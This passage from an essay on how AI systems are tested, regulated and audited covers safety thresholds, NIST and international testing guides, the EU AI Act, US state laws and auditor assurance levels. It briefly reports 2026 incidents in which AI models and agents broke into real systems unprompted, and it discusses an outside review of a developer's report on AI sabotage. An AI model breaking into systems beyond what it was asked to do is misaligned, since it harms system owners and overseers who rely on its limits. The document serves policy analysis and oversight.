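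The August report, published after their paper, partly supports this criticism because its rating is not based on a numerical limit. But Anthropic also raised its own risk rating and published embarrassing failures, which is hard to explain if the report were only for show. In the 2026 incidents, models broke into real systems without anyone asking them to. This makes one of the companies' worries less speculative, though it is far from a threat to human existence.

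Khlaaf and Myers West may also overrate the older thresholds. They say the US set them through broad democratic deliberation, but military and defence officials wrote the matrix that treats one death like a $10 million loss.

Defenders of new methods can reply that the older ones need a written specification of what the software should do, a problem Kroll and Berzins (2022) explain in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report for the US Navy. A specification might require a valve to open when the pressure exceeds a stated level, but a model that learned to recognise tanks from examples has no complete specification.

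MIL-STD-882E has a separate procedure for software because past data are a poor guide to how often a software function will fail. The more control the software has and the worse the possible harm, the more closely engineers must examine its requirements, design and code. This procedure is hard to apply to a neural network because reading the code reveals little about its behaviour, which depends on millions or billions of numbers learned in training.

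Kroll and Berzins think formal proofs of safe limits could help, but warn that the proofs rely on assumptions that are hard to check. They also describe existing safety arguments for AI as ad hoc. Their report therefore supports adapting the old methods but gives little support to the companies' replacements.

Without a specification, it is harder to show that a system meets a threshold, but that does not entitle the developer to choose the threshold. A government can limit outcomes without specifying how the software should recognise anything. For instance, it could allow the targeting aid at most one wrong strike a year in 365,000 nominations. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 1.1 million independent, realistic test cases without an error, probably more than any army could assemble. The government would then have to accept a looser limit, restrict how many targets the aid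 may nominate, or rely partly on the kind of argument found in a safety case.

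## Standards, laws and auditors

No government has set such a limit for AI systems in general. Standards bodies have written guides to test planning that apply to almost any system but don't set a passing score. Lawmakers have written rules for particular uses or companies, and most of these let the company choose the test. A hiring tool, a chatbot and a targeting system could each comply with every rule that applies to it and still have test results with almost nothing in common.

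### NIST's TEVV-Athlon

The TEVV-Athlon framework is the broadest of the guides. NIST released it in August 2026 as a first public draft, numbered AI 200-2, and intends it for every kind of AI, from statistical models to agents. NIST took comments until 6 October and asked, among other things, whether it had properly defined testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

An organisation that follows the framework builds its own assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon, from Events, Tools and Blocks. Events and Tools are the means of testing, and they produce data on Blocks, each of which relates to something the organisation wants to measure. In a test of hiring software, an Event might be a trial run on last year's applications, a Tool might be a questionnaire for recruiters, and a Block might be the gap in interview rates between older and younger applicants.

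In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, the risk consultant Marks (2026) lists the four stages of the work as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate". NIST's draft illustrates them with a sample TEVV-Athlon. The table follows an invented employer through the same stages.

| Stage | What the employer does | What it has to decide for itself |
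|---|---|---|
| Articulate and organize | States its aim, which is to find good applicants without disadvantaging older ones | Whether to look at age at all, or only at the quality of hires |
| Define and construct | Chooses two Blocks: the gap in interview rates, and the change in score when only the graduation year changes | Which Blocks, Events and Tools to use |
| Apply and measure | Reruns last year's applications, then submits pairs of matching résumés | How many cases to run, and who runs them |
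| Synthesize and interrogate | Compares the two results and works out what they mean for its decision | How large a gap is acceptable |

Suppose the software selects 24% of applicants under 40 and 20% of those over 40. The impact ratio is 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule. But in the second test, a résumé loses three points out of 100 when its graduation year moves back 20 years and nothing else changes. An employer who saw only the first result would have been reassured, but the two results together suggest the software reacts to age. According to Marks, NIST recommends combining several methods for this kind of reason and also warns about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people aim for it.

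The framework requires an organisation to decide what it wants to know before it picks a test, which is an improvement on running whichever benchmark is easiest to download. It does not specify which harms to test for, which tests to use or what score counts as a pass. Marks considers this flexibility valuable, because organisations would soon treat a standard list of tests as a formality.

Some organisations would rather not know how their AI systems perform in tests. Suppose a hiring tool would fail five of ten reasonable tests. If an outsider picked three of the ten at random, the tool would pass all three only about 8% of the time. A vendor that first ran the tests privately could pick three that the tool passes, and still present its assessment in four orderly stages. Choosing the tests in advance and publishing the choice would prevent this, but a voluntary framework can't require it.

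NIST itself tried a mixed assessment in its ARIA pilot (NIST, 2025), which combined model testing, red teaming and field testing, and collected both experts' judgements and users' impressions. It summarised the results in "measurement trees", which combine many small results into a few larger ones. The pilot is good evidence that testers can combine such different data. But organisations can customise the trees, so two of them could summarise the same data differently, and somebody still has to decide how much weight to give a rude answer compared with a dangerous one.

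### Narrower guides and unfinished standards

Other documents cover less ground in more detail. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) introduces a draft, AI 800-2, written by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for technical staff who run benchmarks of language models and agents. The draft explains how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. CAISI acknowledges that benchmarks can't meet every objective, but thinks they are particularly useful to testers who are short of time, expertise or money. Comments on the draft closed on 31 March. In July, an international guide based partly on AI 800-2 still linked to the first draft.

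*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, completed in July 2026, is a best-practice guide for outside testers who use existing benchmarks. It is the first such document from NAAIMES, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which used to have "AI Safety Institutes" in its name. The network brings together institutes from ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya.

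NAAIMES addresses some questions that testers often get wrong. For example, it says that models being compared should always be scored the same way but may need different prompts. If one model does best with short instructions and another with long ones, a tester who wants to measure their best performance should give each the prompt that suits it. NAAIMES also recommends checking an automated grader against human judgements on a representative sample, and recording every change to a test and its effect on the results.

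The guide leaves out most of the methods that matter for severe harm, including red teaming, tests of agents, uplift studies, and tests of how a model tends to behave as opposed to what it can do. It also does not cover how to interpret results. NAAIMES plans more guides, with particular attention to agents, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's institute has published its own advice on testing whole systems, which includes building realistic test environments and judging both the outcome and how the system reached it.

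A formal standard is further away. In 2025 NIST published an outline of one, *Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation*. A "zero draft" is a preliminary text that NIST writes using public comments and then hands to a standards body, to speed up a process that can take years. According to NIST, the testing standard was still only an outline on 30 July 2026, although a companion draft on documenting models and datasets had come out that month.

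NIST's finished text will go to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards. If INCITS/AI proposes it and the responsible ISO/IEC subcommittee, SC 42, takes it up, its members can still rewrite it. Even then, the text would not prescribe particular tests, because NIST thinks the field is changing too quickly.

SC 42 has also been writing its own standards. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001 from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. An auditor can certify that a company has procedures for finding and handling risks, but the certificate doesn't include error rates for its products. A 2025 technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, gives an overview of how to test AI systems, and the subcommittee has started work on a separate part about red teaming. These documents give testers shared terms and methods, but they don't set acceptable error rates,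 such as one wrong target in 1,000.

### Which harms the laws cover

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general law. It treats certain uses as high-risk, including software that filters job applications or decides who can get a loan. It also covers AI safety components in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Developers have to test these systems before selling them, using metrics and thresholds they set beforehand, and state the systems' accuracy in the instructions. Developers of hiring software can do the whole assessment themselves.

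An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties for listed uses such as hiring now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028. The European Commission had proposed a delay partly because the technical standards that would explain how to comply were not ready. The Act thus depends on the same slow standards work, and until that work is finished, developers have little guidance on what counts as an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

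The Act's categories have little to do with the severity of harm. The Act classes a bank's consumer loan model as high-risk but not its trading model, which could lose far more money. It also excludes systems made or used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A face recognition system sold only to armies is therefore exempt, but the Act applies if the company also sells the system to police.

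Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties. They must evaluate their models and test them against simulated attacks. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. NAAIMES notes that the code requires evaluations to have internal validity (the test supports the conclusion drawn from it), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (somebody else can repeat the test). Many of the safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed would have difficulty meeting the requirement for external validity.

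American states have focused on the companies that build the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

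California's law addresses catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Knight Capital's loss of $460 million would not have counted even if an AI model had caused it, and neither would 10,000 unfair rejections by a hiring tool. The definition also leaves out lawful activity by the federal government, which would exclude most military use.

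At the federal level, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have voluntarily agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The agreement puts into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so auditors who start on time will at first have to work without them.

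In August 2026, a few weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems, the White House also finalised its own voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House did not publish the framework.

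| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Harms it covers | Does it prescribe a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Duties begin in December 2027 and August 2028 | Unfair hiring and lending, injury from regulated products, some others | It requires testing, but developers choose the metrics and thresholds |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | In force | Large-scale harm, including help to attackers | It requires evaluation and simulated attacks, with no passing score |
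| California SB 53 | In force | Catastrophes, including attacks that a model helps with | No; developers describe their own methods |
| New York RAISE Act | Begins 1 January 2027 | Severe harm from the most advanced models | No; developers publish their own safety frameworks |
| Illinois SB 315 | Begins in 2027, audits in 2028 | Severe harm from the most advanced models | It requires an annual independent audit |
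| White House Accord | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December | Depends on standards due in January | Not yet |
| Federal testing framework | Voluntary and unpublished | Hacking | Yes, but outsiders can't see what it involves |

Rules for a single field tend to be more specific. New York City's Local Law 144 prescribes a calculation for hiring tools, bank supervisors penalise a trading model after a set number of exceptions, and the Pentagon's Manual 5000.101 prescribes a process for testing image classifiers. None of the rules in the table covers jobs lost to software or language models that recommend military strikes.

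### Who tests, and what they are allowed to see

The time available also limits which tests can be run. A presidential order from June 2026 called for companies to give the government access to their best models for up to 30 days before release. At one automated test per second, testers could run about 2.6 million tests in that time. If the model passed them all and the tests were independent, they could rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 860,000. But they could not repeat the laboratory trial with 153 beginners, because the participants' part alone took eight weeks. Tests before release will therefore tend to be ones that a computer can run, whether or not those are the most informative.

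The word "voluntary" may also be misleading. Around 11 June, when the order was still new, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI then limited a release at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. If so, companies face a licensing test that nobody outside the process can examine. Hiding the exact tasks makes sense because companies could train their models on them, but that reason does not apply to the number of tasks, the passing score or the testers' qualifications. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting high-stakes AI on "institutional faith" when there could be verifiable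 evidence.

Most private testers work only with public information and products anyone can buy, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. When a company allows deeper access, it usually does so under an individual contract whose terms are rarely public, and it can influence when the test takes place, what it covers and what the testers publish. A tester may therefore be unable to learn the exact conditions of an earlier test, or whether the company withheld a bad result.

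Money also limits testers. Few can afford $1.9 million for an uplift trial, and long tasks for agents use a lot of computing power. AISI reports that France's institute recommends starting from the decision the test will inform and asking which results would change it. If a company will release its model whatever the score, a cheaper test would do as well. The French institute also suggests running small tests first and investigating further only where they find a problem. This is sensible for common failures, but a small test would probably miss rare ones.

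### How much an auditor can vouch for

Audits described as "independent" can deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show these differences. They focus on companies whose models are no more than a year behind the best.

| Level | What the auditors rely on | Is it possible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company; conclusions are mainly about a particular system | Yes, as the best of current practice |
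| AAL-2 | More private information and fewer of the company's own statements; covers risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again, and a wider check of systems and procedures | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet |

The last row matters because an audit at any lower level could be wrong if the company tried to mislead the auditors. METR acknowledged this after reviewing an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage. It had to take many of the company's claims on good faith, and thought its methods would not work against a developer that tried to manipulate the review.

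METR's later work with Anthropic shows how access has grown. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI that automates research. The review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, although Anthropic had already published a risk assessment of a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR issued the review in two versions because it expected Anthropic to change the report, and it promised another if the changes affected its opinion. Each version has an appendix on how the review worked, which is more than most outside tests offer.

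In October, Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. This should let the team follow up on a suspicion without first asking the company for the right document, and it moves the arrangement closer to AAL-2. But employees see only what their colleagues choose to write down or leave accessible, so this access would not by itself rule out deception. It also involves only one evaluator at one company, so it doesn't show how trustworthy other companies' tests are.

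Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, when a company changes its model or the software around it. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions change. Annual audits like those in Illinois suit things that change slowly, such as who in a company can stop a release. A new model needs its own review, and a chatbot whose instructions change every week needs automated monitoring.

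Auditors also depend on the companies that pay them. An accounting firm with thousands of clients can afford to lose one, but an AI auditor that works for two of the six companies in the White House Accord could lose half its income over an honest but damaging report. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, using standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and making people wait before they move between auditing and the industry. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies.

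Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that would gain from more auditing, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. Under the paper's proposals, the company being audited would still pay the auditor in most cases, at least at first. A levy on all large developers, paid into a fund that assigns the auditors, would reduce the risk that an auditor loses a client by writing an unfavourable report. The levy would require a law, since a company that objects to auditors has no reason to pay for them voluntarily.

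### One standard or many?

In *AI Red Teaming* (2024), CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, argued that AI testing belongs within ordinary software testing, which has more than four decades of experience behind it, and that AI specialists should not reinvent it. The argument has a lot of merit. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes about 300 tests without a failure, whether the system approves loans or identifies tanks. The effect of a low base rate and the error that a careless grader adds don't depend on the system's purpose either. Testers in one field could therefore save years by borrowing methods from another.

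The same general-purpose model may end up in a bank, a recruitment firm and a military headquarters. According to NIST's outline for the testing standard, the model's developer understands how it works but may not know how customers use it, while customers have the opposite problem. If each field has its own terms and reports, information gets lost between them. Even within AI, people use "red teaming" to mean different things. A recruiter who receives an excellent benchmark score from a vendor has to work out, as Marks puts it, what the evaluation proved, and a common format would make that much easier.

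Ordinary software testing relies on a written specification, which a trained model lacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asked NIST to provide separate, detailed guidance for advanced general-purpose AI because it raises distinct testing problems. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported voluntary, industry-led standards because they can adapt to new technology. Both groups represent companies that would have to follow the rules and would find voluntary standards more comfortable than compulsory ones. The forum is still right that general-purpose AI needs its own guidance, since a test such as an uplift study, which is a sensible way to find out whether a chatbot helps attackers, is useless for checking a trading model.

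The main problem may be a lack of evidence rather than a shortage of frameworks. Many organisations have policies that require TEVV, but few can produce evidence of how a system performs where people use it, according to *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026). The paper promotes its own framework, so its authors have an interest in finding the existing ones inadequate. Still, the gap it describes also appears in hiring audits that use test data and in military tests that leave out the officer who approves the target.

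The two positions mostly concern different parts of a test, so they are easier to reconcile than they look. Reporting could be the same everywhere, since any tester can state how many independent cases there were, how many failed, who chose them, how often the grader is wrong, what the test left out and who paid for it. With that information, a reader could work out how much a small hiring audit or a series of targeting trials with no failures proves, which is rarely possible with today's reports.

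Secrecy is only a partial objection to common reporting. AISI reports that Canada's institute recommends publishing a test's purpose and method while withholding dangerous details, such as questions about weapons or working ways to bypass a safeguard. Armies could report their own tests in much the same way.

A single committee setting test methods and passing scores for all AI would probably settle on wording vague enough for everyone to accept. The Basel Committee could agree on a limit for trading models because financial losses have a common unit. A committee for hiring tools would have to choose between the impact ratio, the significance test and some measure of qualifications, which is partly a dispute about what fairness means. A committee for targeting systems would have to decide how many wrong strikes a government may risk. Engineers who know how to test lifts or trading models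 have no special authority on either question.
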